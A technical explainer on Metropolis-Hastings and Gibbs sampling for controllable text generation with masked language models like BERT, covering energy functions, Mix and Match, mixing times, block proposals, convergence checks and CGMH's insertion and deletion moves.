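A masked language model like BERT gives every token in its vocabulary a nonzero probability. If all energies are finite, one-token changes can therefore turn any text into any other of the same length. Two common modifications can make this impossible. If we only propose BERT's most likely tokens, the current token may not be among them. The probability of proposing it again is then zero, so the sampler rejects every replacement at that position. A hard constraint can also divide the permitted texts into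 groups that one-token changes can't connect. Suppose the second and third words must be either "New York" or "Los Angeles". Changing one word at a time has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", which both have infinite energy, so a chain that starts at "New York" never reaches "Los Angeles".

The sampler can go through the positions in order or pick them at random, because any sequence of steps leaves the target distribution unchanged if each kind of step does (Ou, 2024, *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*).

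None of this determines how many steps are enough. Early texts in the chain still depend on the starting text, so users usually discard them. Neighbouring texts are also nearly identical, so 1,000 steps provide far less information than 1,000 independent samples.

### Why BERT's predictions do not give a valid Gibbs sampler

Gibbs sampling is a special case that never rejects a proposal. It redraws one token at a time from that token's exact distribution under the target, given all the other tokens. The two factors in the acceptance ratio then cancel, so the ratio is always 1.

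Gibbs sampling can generate text by repeatedly redrawing one token given all the others. BERT predicts hidden tokens from the rest of the text, and in 2019 Alex Wang and Kyunghyun Cho proposed using it for Gibbs sampling. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis–Hastings* (Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) showed that the argument for doing so fails, because BERT's predictions need not be consistent with any single distribution over whole texts.

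Their counterexample uses texts of two letters, each either a or b. Suppose that when a model predicts the first letter from the second, it gives a 99 per cent probability that they match. When it predicts the second letter from the first, it gives a and b 50 per cent each. No distribution over the four possible texts fits both predictions. Under the second prediction, half of all texts end in a and half in b. The first prediction then makes aa 99 times as common as ab, but the second makes them equally common.

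If we run Gibbs sampling on these predictions anyway, the result depends on the order of the updates. The letters match 99 per cent of the time just after the sampler redraws the first letter, and 50 per cent of the time just after it redraws the second. If the sampler picks a position at random at every step, they match 74.5 per cent of the time.

Contradictions like this are possible because a masked model's predictions have more free numbers than a distribution over texts does. *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) gives the counts. With V possible tokens and texts of length L, a distribution has V^L − 1 free numbers, while the predictions of single hidden tokens have L(V^L − V^(L−1)). For the two-letter texts, that is three against four, so the fourth number can contradict the other three. An autoregressive model has exactly V^L − 1 free numbers, so its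 predictions can't contradict each other in this way.

They also measured the contradictions in real models. For RoBERTa, a better-trained version of BERT, they collected 7,431 sets of four word pairs that fit the same context, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs". Each set involves eight conditional probabilities, and any seven determine the eighth. The calculated value typically differed from RoBERTa's own by a factor of 2.3 for the base model and 2.2 for the large one. Much larger masked models have the problem too. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, gave different answers 14 per cent of the time when the same multiple-choice question was masked in two ways.

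*Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) explains that if a masked language model's predictions were compatible, one could reconstruct the distribution behind them. *Towards Probabilistically-Sound Beam Search with Masked Language Models* (2024) concludes from earlier studies that BERT's predictions do not appear to be compatible.

The uncorrected sampler is invalid only in a limited sense, because it does converge. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2022) points out that different fixed orders of updating positions may lead to different distributions, but that choosing positions at random leads to a single one. That distribution may even describe English well, but it is not the target distribution of an energy we have chosen, and the procedure has no way to include a classifier.

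### Two energies from a masked model

Goyal and colleagues separate the two jobs. They define an energy for whole texts and use BERT's predictions only to propose changes, which the acceptance rule then corrects. The first of their energies, E_raw, is the sum of raw scores that Mireshghallah and colleagues later used as their fluency term. The second, E_norm, uses log-probabilities instead:

E_raw(x) = −Σ s_t(x_t)

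E_norm(x) = −Σ log p_BERT(x_t | all other tokens)

The sum runs over the positions t, each masked in turn, and s_t(w) is the logit BERT gives to token w at position t. To get the log-probability of w, we subtract from this logit the logarithm of the sum of exp(s_t(w′)) over all tokens w′ in the vocabulary.

The two energies can rank texts differently. Adding 5 to every logit at one position leaves BERT's predictions unchanged but lowers E_raw by 5. BERT's training depends only on its predictions, so it doesn't determine the overall level of the logits. This shift doesn't affect E_norm, but E_raw produced better sentences in open-ended generation. E_norm isn't the negative log-probability of the text, because each of its terms is conditioned on all the other tokens.

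Gibbs sampling from either energy would be valid but far too expensive. To redraw one token exactly, we would have to compute the energy of the text with each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens in that position. The Metropolis-Hastings version computes it for only one candidate:

1. Choose a length and fill every position with a mask. Replace the masks with tokens drawn from BERT, accepting everything until there is a complete text.
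2. Pick a position and mask its token.
3. Run BERT once and draw a new token from its prediction. The same run also gives the probability of the old token, because the two texts are identical once that position is masked.
4. Compute the energy of the new text by masking each position in turn.
5. Accept the new token with probability min(1, exp(E_old − E_new) · p_BERT(old) / p_BERT(new)). Otherwise put the old token back.
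6. Continue until the sampler has made several sweeps, where a sweep is one pass over all the positions.

The number of BERT runs grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text needs more steps per sweep and more runs per step. If we store the energy of the current text, each step takes one run for the proposal and one per token for the new energy. Fifteen sweeps over 20 tokens then take 6,300 runs, compared with 300 for uncorrected sampling. For 50 tokens the number is 38,250, about six times as many. A graphics processor can handle the runs within one energy calculation in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence. Goyal and colleagues note that with an energy that doesn't mask each position separately, the number of runs would grow only in proportion to the length.

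An autoregressive model is a natural alternative source for the energy because it can score a whole text in one run. While debugging, Goyal and colleagues combined GPT-2's energy with BERT's proposals. The text was decent, but the sampler rejected many proposals because the two models assigned different probabilities to tokens. There is also no reason to sample GPT-2 this way, since it can generate exact samples from left to right. The method is useful only when the energy includes something the left-to-right model lacks.

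### Does the correction improve the text?

Goyal and colleagues first tested the sampler on German-to-English translation, using a masked model trained to translate. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. The corrected sampler with E_norm scored 24.7, and uncorrected Gibbs sampling scored 9.0. Restricting the proposals to the most likely tokens, which together held 80 per cent of the probability, narrowed the gap, with the corrected sampler scoring 27.2 and the uncorrected one 23.6. Gradually sharpening the target distribution around its most probable texts brought the corrected sampler with E_raw to 30.1 on the full test set, close to the 30.2 of an ordinary autoregressive translator.

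Free writing was harder. Three people rated 120 sentences for coherence and fluency on a four-point scale. For BERT-base, the correction raised the coherence score from 1.23 to 1.6 with E_norm and 2.05 with E_raw, but even the best sentences were only moderately coherent. The larger version of BERT did no better. The chains also moved slowly, since only about one step in ten changed the text.

Yamakoshi and colleagues found the opposite with much longer chains. They ran BERT for 50,000 sweeps, while Goyal and colleagues had used about 33 for translation and 100 for free writing. More than 1,000 people rated sentences from 0 ("very weird") to 100 ("completely natural"). Among 11-token sentences, those from uncorrected sampling at random positions scored 15 points higher than those from Metropolis-Hastings. The word frequencies of the uncorrected samples were also closer to those of BERT's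 training text, with a rank correlation of 0.75 compared with 0.48 for Metropolis-Hastings.

Yamakoshi and colleagues suggest two reasons for the disagreement. A translation has to stay close to its source, so it has less room to drift into strange text, and the corrected sampler's weaknesses may appear only late in a chain. They found that the lowest energies often belonged to phrases such as "Papua New Guinea", in which each word is almost certain given the others. This is a fault in the energy, and a sampler that follows the energy accurately will reproduce it.

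For unsteered text, this is good evidence for leaving out the acceptance step. It matters less for steering, because a classifier can affect the result through that step, and sampling without it gives BERT's ordinary output.

### Mix and Match

Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick applied the sampler to steering in Mix and Match (Mireshghallah et al., 2022). The system computes fluency with E_raw from BERT-base and draws proposals from BERT's predictions. Besides the energy terms described earlier, two of its tasks use counts of words from a list.

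To continue a prompt, the system starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of masks and never replaces the prompt's tokens. The chain then samples from the target distribution restricted to texts with those tokens in those positions. The fixed tokens could also be in the middle or at the end. To revise a sentence, the system starts from the original and can change any token. Each output comes from a separate chain. Mireshghallah and colleagues say that chains usually run for 8 to 15 sweeps, although their appendix lists 5 for the formality task.

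The acceptance formula in their paper appears to contain a misprint. It shows BERT's probability for the new token both above and below the line, so the two factors cancel and leave only the change in energy. The correct rule has the old token's probability on top:

min(1, exp(−E(x̄)) · p_BERT(x_i | x_−i) / (exp(−E(x)) · p_BERT(x̄_i | x_−i)))

Here x̄ is the proposed text, i is the masked position and x_−i is the rest of the text. Ou prints this form, which matches the algorithm of Goyal and colleagues. It also matches Mireshghallah and colleagues' verbal explanation that a token BERT seldom proposes is easier to accept. With the misprinted formula, the sampler in the worked step would return from "great" to "bad" 7.8 per cent of the time instead of 3.9, and "great" would end up 6.4 times as common as "bad" instead of 12.8 times.

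### Revising sentences

One task was to change how much agency a character has. In one successful revision, "mary needed new shoes" became "mary got new shoes". The test set had 549 sentences from short stories, and revisions were checked for the target level of agency using a list of verbs. With only the classifier controlling agency, Mix and Match succeeded 69 per cent of the time, the same as the basic version of PowerTransformer, a model trained for this task. Adding a count of the listed verbs to the energy raised Mix and Match's success rate to 89 per cent, compared with 85 for PowerTransformer's stronger version.

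That last comparison favours Mix and Match, since its energy included the same list used to judge the results. A comparison within the system is more informative. With the same energy terms, the sampler succeeded 77 per cent of the time when it could replace only the verb that the dataset marked as the problem, so letting it change other words added 12 percentage points. Some revisions were poor, however. For example, "Whitney is going to fail her test" became "whitney is set to get her test".

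For sentiment, the system had to reverse the opinion in 1,000 sentences from Yelp reviews. Mireshghallah and colleagues varied the weights of the three terms, which shows what each one does:

| Terms in the energy | Tokens changed | Wanted sentiment | Median perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 8.4 | 85% | 3,825 |
| Fluency only | 5.9 | 29% | 101 |
| Fluency and classifier | 7.1 | 97% | 143 |
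| Fluency and closeness to source | 0.002 | 5% | 110 |
| All three | 1.8 | 83% | 192 |

A separate classifier judged the sentiment, because accuracy is higher when measured with the classifier used in the energy, and GPT-2 measured perplexity. With that classifier as the only energy term, the sampler wrote near-gibberish that still counted as having the right sentiment. With only the first two terms, it wrote fluent sentences that had little to do with the source. The term that counts changed tokens preserves the meaning. Starting from the source sentence isn't enough, because the sampler can rewrite it in eight sweeps.

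The full energy did slightly better than two systems trained for the task, which reached about 80 per cent while changing around four tokens per sentence. With a lower weight on closeness, Mix and Match reached 90 per cent while changing 2.8 tokens. Such small edits are often enough to change a sentence's sentiment, as when "It is a cool place, with lots to see and try" became "it is a stupid place, with nothing to see and try". But they can also produce illogical sentences. In this example, having nothing to try does not follow from the place being stupid.

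Changing a sentence's formality usually requires restructuring it, and the results on this task, from 1,051 sentences about music and entertainment, are harder to interpret. The separate classifier classified 19 to 23 per cent of Mix and Match's attempts to make a sentence formal as successful, compared with 3 and 8 per cent for the two trained systems. But it classified only 9 per cent of the formal versions written by people as formal, so it is unreliable for this task. When making sentences informal, all the systems succeeded more than 94 per cent of the time. Mix and Match's wording was closer to the human versions, but its perplexity was higher, about 200 against 123 and 144. Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute this partly to leftover symbols such as ":)", which the trained systems removed because they rewrote the whole sentence.

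### Writing from a prompt

Mireshghallah and colleagues compared Mix and Match with PPLM on 14 short prompts, such as "the lake" and "the movie", with 20 positive and 20 negative continuations of each at three lengths. According to the separate classifier, Mix and Match produced the intended sentiment 65 to 69 per cent of the time and PPLM 58 to 61 per cent. Automatic measures did little to show which was more fluent, because each system scored better under the model it uses to generate text, which is GPT-2 for PPLM and BERT for Mix and Match.

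Mix and Match lost its fluency advantage as the texts grew longer. Human raters preferred it for fluency in 71.1 per cent of pairs at 12 tokens, 62.9 per cent at 20 and 46.7 per cent at 50. (The published shares for 12 tokens add up to 101 per cent, so one of them is slightly wrong.) The study used 240 pairs, and even if it used that many at each length, the 46.7 per cent result could be chance variation around an even split.

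Part of that advantage may come from Mix and Match's tendency to produce complete sentences of the required length, since BERT conditions on the whole sentence, including its final full stop. PPLM generates text from left to right until it reaches the limit, and many of its published samples break off mid-sentence, such as "the lake is a great spot for swimming, diving and snorke". Raters comparing the two will probably call the complete sentence more fluent, and a break affects a larger share of a 12-token text than of a 50-token one.

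The comparison with FUDGE used seven topics, 20 prompts per topic and samples of 20 tokens. Mix and Match used the count of topic words as its energy term. FUDGE's samples contained more of these words (a score of 1.45 against 1.21), but both methods scored far above unguided GPT-2 (0.23). Raters preferred the fluency of Mix and Match in 63.5 per cent of pairs, although FUDGE's samples tend to break off. A word count is a crude definition of a topic. For example, one published Mix and Match sample on outer space describes a "performance space" that is "packed with classical music".

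Mix and Match took 8 seconds to write a 20-token text from a prompt, compared with 16 for PPLM and 0.4 for FUDGE, which first needs a classifier trained on partial texts. Mix and Match took 3 seconds to revise a sentence of that length. Sampling and tuning the weights for all the experiments took 10 to 14 days on four graphics cards. Mireshghallah and colleagues considered Mix and Match fast enough for work that doesn't need an immediate answer, but in slides from April 2023 they put faster sampling first on their list of open questions.

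## Why one-token changes explore slowly

A Metropolis-Hastings chain eventually approaches its target distribution, and the mixing time measures how long that takes. Running the same sampler for t steps from two different texts gives two probability distributions over the final text, one for each starting text. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no text has positive probability under both.

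The mixing time is the number of steps after which this distance is at most 1/4 for every pair of starting texts (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010, *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time*). Each further mixing time divides the distance by at least four, so after ten mixing times the starting text has almost no influence.

### The barrier between two good sentences

Suppose we want to make "How are you?" Shakespearean. As *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* points out, "How art thou?" needs two new words, and a sampler that changes one word at a time will probably reject the intermediate "How art you?" The other possible intermediate, "How are thou?", is no better.

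We can calculate how much such a sentence slows the chain. Let x be the current text and x′ the improbable one next to it. Under detailed balance, π(x) · q(x′ | x) · A(x → x′) equals π(x′) times the chance of proposing and accepting the reverse move. That chance is at most 1, so dividing by π(x) gives

q(x′ | x) · A(x → x′) ≤ π(x′)/π(x) = exp(−(E(x′) − E(x)))

The left side is the chance of proposing and accepting x′ in one attempt. If the energy of "How art you?" is 7 higher than that of "How are you?", this chance is at most exp(−7), or about 1 in 1,097. The chain therefore needs more than 1,000 attempts on average to reach the intermediate sentence, and it may then go back to "How are you?".

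The bound holds for every proposal distribution, because a faithful chain spends a share π(x′) of its steps at x′ and can't cross x′ more often than it visits x′. If a better proposal suggests "art" ten times as often, the acceptance rule compensates by cutting the acceptance probability to a tenth. A bad proposal can make the crossing even slower. BERT was trained on modern English, so it seldom suggests "art" after "How". If it did so once in 10,000 attempts, the crossing would take at least 10,000 attempts on average, even if the sampler accepted every such suggestion.

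In a 20-token sentence, each word gets one step in twenty, so 1,097 attempts at one word take about 22,000 steps. A run of 15 sweeps, the upper end of the usual range for Mix and Match, has at most about a 1.4 per cent chance of getting from x to x′. The barrier may be higher when more words have to agree. If every route passes through a text whose energy is 14 higher, reaching that text takes at least 1.2 million attempts on average.

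### How often the chains moved

In translation, the sampler of Goyal and colleagues changed the text in only 11 to 13 per cent of steps, even though it accepted about 90 per cent of its proposals. In most steps the masked model proposed the token that was already there, and the sampler always accepts such a proposal because nothing changes. Since the sampler rejected about 10 per cent of all proposals, only a little over 20 per cent can have contained a new token, and it accepted slightly more than half of those.

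In free writing, the share of steps that changed the text was also low, at 8 to 10 per cent, but there it was because the sampler rejected most of the many new tokens BERT proposed.

Goyal and colleagues tried to improve the proposals by varying their temperature, a number that divides the logits before the model converts them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens more common, and one below 1 concentrates the proposals on the most likely tokens. In free writing, the share of steps that changed the text was 9 per cent at temperatures of 1.2 and 1.0, 8 per cent at 0.8 and 6 per cent at 0.5. Higher temperatures produce more unsuitable words, which the sampler rejects, while lower temperatures produce proposals that mostly repeat the current word.

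They also varied how strictly the proposals were limited to the most likely tokens, which is called nucleus truncation. These are the results for translation with E_norm:

| Probability kept | Steps that changed the text | BLEU | Steps that changed the text in uncorrected sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11% | 24.7 | 36% |
| 99% | 12% | 25.0 | 33% |
| 95% | 10% | 26.2 | 22% |
| 90% | 7% | 27.4 | 10% |
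| 80% | 5% | 27.2 | 6% |

The translations improved while the chain moved less than half as often, so a higher quality score is not evidence of better exploration. This result suits someone who wants one good translation, but not someone who wants samples that represent the whole target distribution.

### Traps in BERT's own predictions

The sampler can move slowly even without the acceptance step. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) studied the uncorrected sampler with positions chosen at random. They ran 30 BERT chains of 10,000 steps each at a temperature of 1 and found 17 traps, periods of 150 to 4,950 steps in which the text's meaning hardly changed.

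The longest trap was a string of 15 full stops. BERT gave each one a probability of at least 0.997, so a step changed the text at most 0.3 per cent of the time, and the other 14 full stops then made a change back likely. A more sensible sentence about a theme song for "jesus christ superstar" lasted 650 steps. A chain can also explore very little while its text keeps changing. One chain spent more than 3,000 steps moving between versions of a sentence that gave a population density per square mile.

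Sana and colleagues also proved when this sampler mixes quickly. They measured how far a change to one token can shift the prediction for another, in total variation distance, and added up these influences for each position. If the largest sum, α, is below 1, two chains can share their random choices in such a way that their texts become more alike on average at every step. A text of n tokens then comes within a distance ε of the long-run distribution in at most

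n/(1 − α) · (log n + log(1/ε)) steps.

Sana and colleagues' estimate of α for BERT fell below 1 only at a temperature of about 11, far above the range in which BERT writes coherent text. In practice, chains mixed quickly at much lower temperatures. Pairs of RoBERTa chains started from unrelated passages began to merge within 10,000 steps at temperatures of about 1.5 to 2, with longer texts needing higher temperatures. Sana and colleagues suspect that BERT mixes faster than their theorem predicts because the chain soon moves to incoherent texts, where words constrain each other less, and spends most of its time there. If so, raising the temperature removes the traps largely by making the text incoherent.

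The paper also gives a bound for slow mixing. Suppose that whenever replacing a token would take the chain out of a group of texts, the current token's logit is at least Δ higher than the replacement's. The chance of leaving in one step is then at most V · exp(−Δ/τ), where V is the vocabulary size and τ is the temperature. This bound depends exponentially on Δ, as it would on an energy barrier, but it is too loose to predict actual mixing times. For the string of full stops, it guarantees only that mixing takes at least 0.014 steps.

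### Masking several words at once

A sampler that changes "are" and "you" together doesn't need to visit "How art you?". Goyal and colleagues tested this by masking several positions, not necessarily adjacent, and having the masked model fill them all in one run. The proposal probability is the product of the new tokens' probabilities, each conditioned only on the unmasked tokens. The sampler then accepts or rejects the proposal by the usual rule.

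In translation, the share of steps that changed the text rose from about 12 to 41 per cent, and BLEU with E_norm rose from 24.7 to 26.8. In free writing, the share rose only from about 9 to 20 per cent, because the sampler rejected many more of the larger changes. Goyal and colleagues therefore started with large blocks and gradually shrank them to single tokens, so that the chain made big changes while the text was still poor and small corrections later.

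The weakness of these proposals is that the model chooses each masked word independently of the others. Suppose that "How … …?" should become "How art thou?" 5 per cent of the time and "How are you?" otherwise. A model that predicts each word correctly gives "art" and "thou" a probability of 5 per cent each. Because the words are drawn independently, they occur together in only 1 proposal in 400 instead of 1 in 20, and almost 10 per cent of proposals mix the old form with the new. With three linked words, each at 5 per cent, all three would occur together in only 1 proposal in 8,000.

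*Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues, 2024) shows that redrawing k tokens jointly from their exact distribution improves a standard measure of mixing speed by a factor of at least k. But it also proves that when a Transformer, the type of network behind these language models, predicts all k tokens in parallel, it can only draw them independently of each other. The paper illustrates the difference with a simplified model in which a cluster of two-valued variables strongly tend to take the same value. Jointly redrawing a large enough block finds the most probable state in one step with high probability. A sampler that updates every variable independently and in parallel can fail to reach that state for any given number of steps, if the cluster is large enough and its links are strong enough. The problem is milder in real translations,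 where systems that generated words in parallel wrongly repeated a word at least twice as often as autoregressive ones.

Filling the masked positions one after another lets each new word depend on the previous ones, but requires more model runs per proposal. Rewriting the whole sentence with an autoregressive model extends this approach to every word.

### Annealing and warm starts

Another way to get past a barrier is to lower it temporarily. If we divide the energy by a temperature T, a barrier of 7 becomes 3.5 at T = 2, and the bound on the chance of crossing it rises to 1 in 33 per attempt. At T = 0.5 the barrier becomes 14, and the bound falls to 1 in 1.2 million. Annealing reduces T gradually, so that the chain can settle in a good region before the barriers around it become too high to cross easily.

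Goyal and colleagues lowered T by 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 per sweep in their annealed translations. Faster cooling led to lower energies but more rejections and lower BLEU scores. The final texts are not samples from the original target, because a chain at a temperature below 1 favours the lowest energies more strongly than the target does. Replica exchange avoids this by running chains at several temperatures side by side and swapping texts between them.

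A warm start reduces the distance the chain has to travel. For translation, Goyal and colleagues first replaced all the masks with the model's most likely tokens. The resulting text scored 20.3 BLEU, about ten points below the score after annealed sampling. When the task is to revise a sentence, the original is already a warm start. A warm start saves time if the starting text lies in the region that holds most of the target's probability. But it does not lower the barriers between regions, so if the target has several separate regions, a short run will return texts only from the one where it began.

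Large autoregressive models have the same difficulty. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) warn that a poor start or proposal can make the number of steps exponentially large, especially for long texts. To reduce this risk, they sample from a series of intermediate distributions, starting each stage with the text from the previous one. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) also works in stages for this reason.

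### Sampling one token inside a diffusion model

One-token proposals can work well if the chain only has to choose a single token. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them in diffusion language models, which start with a row of masks and fill them in over many steps, not necessarily left to right. The target is the model's probability for the whole text, raised to a power α. Sampling from it exactly requires raising each token's own probability to α and multiplying the result by a lookahead factor that sums over all ways of completing the text.

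That sum is intractable, so Fang and colleagues treat the remaining positions as independent. The logarithm of the lookahead factor for a token v, which we can call Δ(v), then takes one run of the model to estimate. For the proposal they use the token probabilities raised to α and rescaled, without the lookahead. Everything else cancels in the acceptance rule, which leaves

A(v → w) = min(1, exp(Δ(w) − Δ(v))).

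The proposal differs from its target only by the lookahead factor, so it fits much better than BERT's predictions fit an energy with a classifier. The chain also doesn't have to pass through improbable sentences, because it can replace any candidate token with any other in one step while the undecided positions stay masked. This version is called independent Metropolis-Hastings because the proposals don't depend on the current candidate, which also lets the model evaluate them all in one batch.

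The acceptance rate stayed above 97 per cent. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 8-billion-parameter model WeDLM-8B answered 9.4 per cent of problems correctly per attempt with its usual method. It scored 9.5 per cent with one proposal per token, 11.4 per cent with seven, and 11.0 per cent with either 15 or 31. Accuracy stopped rising beyond seven proposals, which is better evidence of fast mixing than the acceptance rate, because that rate may again include many proposals that repeat the current token.

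The sampler helped mostly over repeated attempts. Compared with LLaDA-8B's default method, which fills in its most confident predictions first, it raised the chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts on MATH500 problems from 46.5 to 70.0 per cent. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 34.9 to 36.0 per cent. Filling positions in random order already reached 63.0 per cent over 16 attempts, but only 25.1 per cent on a single one. On programming tasks, the default method was slightly better for single attempts.

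Because the lookahead is approximate, the finished text would not be an exact sample from the target even with perfect mixing at every token. The model also can't revise a token once the sampler has chosen it, so this method loses the main advantage of working on complete texts.

### How to check convergence

Nobody can compute the mixing time of a chain over real texts, so users look for signs that it has not converged, for example by tracking the energy or the classifier's score along the chain. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) plots a readability score and its running average for a chain of children's stories. But the running average also looks stable when the chain is trapped.

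Several chains provide a better test. The usual statistic, R̂, is the standard deviation of the number across all chains divided by the typical standard deviation within a single chain. If the chains are in different regions, R̂ is above 1. Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend at least four chains with diverse starting points and an R̂ below 1.01, because chains can meet the older limit of 1.1 well before they converge. They also recommend an effective sample size above 400, so that the correlated samples carry more information than 400 independent ones would. The traditional R̂ missed a chain with only a third of the variance of the other three, but their rank-based version detects it.

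These checks depend on where the chains start. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) gives an example in which R̂ falls below the usual limits although all the chains have explored only one part of the target. Chains that all start from "How are you?" may agree because none has crossed the barrier. Starting half of them from "How art thou?" would expose this, but it requires already knowing about the second region. In the annealing experiment, Goyal and colleagues accepted every proposal for the first two sweeps so that their chains would follow similar paths. The BLEU scores then had a standard deviation of only 0.13 between runs, but this agreement gives no information about regions that none of the chains visited.

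Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no general test can efficiently determine whether a chain has mixed. Bhatnagar and colleagues show that it is computationally hard to tell a chain that is close to its target after t steps from one that is still far away after several times as many. This is true even if the tester knows the starting point and a correct upper limit on the mixing time. The result is for the worst case, so a test may still work for many text samplers, but agreement between chains can't prove that they have mixed.

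A more direct check is to compare a chain's samples with exact samples from its target distribution. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* does this for LLaMA-7B's distribution of paraphrases of a 13-token sentence, which the model can sample exactly by generating from left to right. The average energy of the chains' samples was further from that of 1,000 exact samples after 130 one-token steps than after ten whole-sentence rewrites. This mismatch shows that the one-token chains had not converged, although matching average energies would not have proved that they had.

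## Fixed length, and moves that insert or delete words

A sampler that only replaces tokens cannot change the length of a text. If its chain starts with 12 tokens, it can at best sample from the target distribution restricted to 12-token texts. Running a second chain at 13 tokens wouldn't show which length is more probable, because that depends on the ratio of the two lengths' normalising constants, which neither chain measures.

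### Choosing a length in advance

Users of such a sampler have to fix the text's length before sampling starts. In Mix and Match, the user chooses how many masks follow a prompt, and a revised sentence keeps the length of its source. Goyal and colleagues used a predictor to estimate the length from the source sentence for translation, and drew a random length between 15 and 45 for each chain in free writing. If the length is wrong, the sampler has to pad the text or leave something out.

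A fixed length does little harm when a few substitutions are enough, such as changing "worst" to "finest" in a restaurant review. It matters more when the target text is usually longer or shorter than the source. *A Block Metropolis-Hastings Sampler for Controllable Energy-based Text Generation* includes the line "Thou wouldst else have made thy tale large", which a human rendered in modern English as "Oh, you're wrong." Mix and Match only changed "large" to "simpler". In the same paper, it made only 8 per cent of informal sentences formal, but made 95 per cent of formal sentences informal. The fixed length and the difficulty of changing several words together probably both contributed to the low figure, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

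Metropolis-Hastings does not require a fixed length. It only requires that the sampler can undo every move, so a proposal that can insert a word must also be able to delete it. *Language modeling with Neural trans-dimensional random fields* (Wang and Ou, 2017) uses a sampler that adds or removes words at the end of a sentence. Later systems change the length by rewriting the whole text with a prompted model or, like *QUEST* (2024), by regenerating its end.

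### How CGMH edits a sentence

Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *CGMH*, allowed insertions and deletions anywhere in the sentence, four years before Mix and Match. Their target is

π(x) ∝ p(x) · c₁(x) · … · c_k(x),

where p(x) is a language model's probability for the sentence and each c is a score for one constraint. To write a sentence from keywords, they used a hard constraint requiring all the keywords to appear. For paraphrasing and grammar correction, c(x) measures how similar the sentence is to its source. The language models were small recurrent networks, an older design than the Transformer.

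At each step, CGMH picks a position and chooses replacement, insertion or deletion with a probability of one third each. Scoring every replacement would be too slow, so it makes a shortlist with two language models, one running left to right and the other right to left, and drops any word that either model gives a low probability. It then scores the sentence with each remaining word in place and draws one of these sentences in proportion to its target probability. An insertion puts a placeholder in a gap and fills it in the same way, while a deletion removes the word.

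Miao and colleagues argue that these moves can turn any sentence into any other, because the chain can delete every word and then insert the new ones. A keyword constraint rules out the empty sentence, but the chain can still reorder the keywords by inserting a second copy of one and deleting the original.

The shortlist weakens this argument, as does limiting BERT's proposals to its most likely tokens. If a word is not on the shortlist for its own position, exact Metropolis-Hastings must reject both its deletion and its replacement, although Miao and colleagues treat all replacements as certain to be accepted. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) notes more generally that some proposals in earlier work may leave certain texts unreachable from others, which can break the guarantee of convergence.

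### The acceptance ratio for an insertion

Suppose the current sentence x has n words and the sampler proposes x′ by inserting the word w. It first chooses to insert, with probability p_ins, then picks one of the n + 1 gaps, including the two ends, and finally draws the word with probability g(w). To undo this, it has to choose a deletion, with probability p_del, and then pick that word out of the n + 1 words in x′. The acceptance ratio is therefore

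[π(x′) · p_del · 1/(n+1)] / [π(x) · p_ins · 1/(n+1) · g(w)] = π(x′)/π(x) · p_del/(p_ins · g(w))

The factors for choosing a position cancel. The ratio for the reverse deletion is one divided by this.

Suppose a new word multiplies the text's probability by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the sampler proposes it with probability 0.1. If insertions and deletions are equally likely, the acceptance ratio is 0.05/0.1, or about 0.5. The sampler accepts this insertion about half the time and always accepts the reverse deletion, which has a ratio of about 2.

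Miao and colleagues' ratios contain p_ins, p_del and g(w), but no factors for choosing a position. Omitting them is correct if an insertion picks one of the n + 1 gaps. However, they describe the sampler as selecting one of the existing words and inserting at its position, which gives n choices for the insertion and n + 1 for the reverse deletion. The ratio then needs an extra factor of n/(n + 1). For a nine-word sentence, this lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.45.

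Without that factor, the chain samples from a distribution proportional to n · π(x) instead of π(x). A 20-word sentence then appears twice as often as it should relative to a 10-word one. This is a small error, since one extra word often changes p(x) by much more than a factor of two. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) gives the factors as 1/(n+1) for an insertion into n tokens and 1/n for a deletion from n tokens. The deletion that reverses an insertion starts from n + 1 tokens, so its factor is also 1/(n+1) and the two cancel.

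When paraphrasing, CGMH accepted 8 to 11 per cent of insertions and 3 to 5 per cent of deletions. Both rates can be low, even though the acceptance ratios for an insertion and the deletion that undoes it are reciprocals, because most proposals insert a word where none fits or delete one the sentence needs. CGMH draws each new word in proportion to the probability of the resulting sentence, so the insertion ratio doesn't depend on which word it draws. If insertions and deletions are equally likely to be proposed, the ratio is the summed probability of the sentences made by putting each shortlisted word in the gap, divided by the probability of the original sentence.

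### Keywords, paraphrases and corrections

To write a sentence from keywords, CGMH started with only the keywords and took about 150 steps to reach a fluent sentence. It turned "lottery" and "scholarships" into "But the lottery has provided scholarships." Three volunteers rated the quality of 100 sentences per method on a scale from 0 to 1. CGMH scored 0.45 with one keyword and 0.65 with four. Grid beam search, a left-to-right search that enforces keywords, scored 0.32 with one keyword and 0.55 with four.

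Miao and colleagues tested paraphrasing on questions from the website Quora. One chain turned "what movie do you like most" into "which movie do you think is the best" through six one-word moves, including three insertions and one deletion. The best version of CGMH achieved a BLEU score of 20.9 against human paraphrases. The best system trained on 100,000 pairs of paraphrases scored 22.9, and the best one trained on 50,000 pairs scored 20.2.

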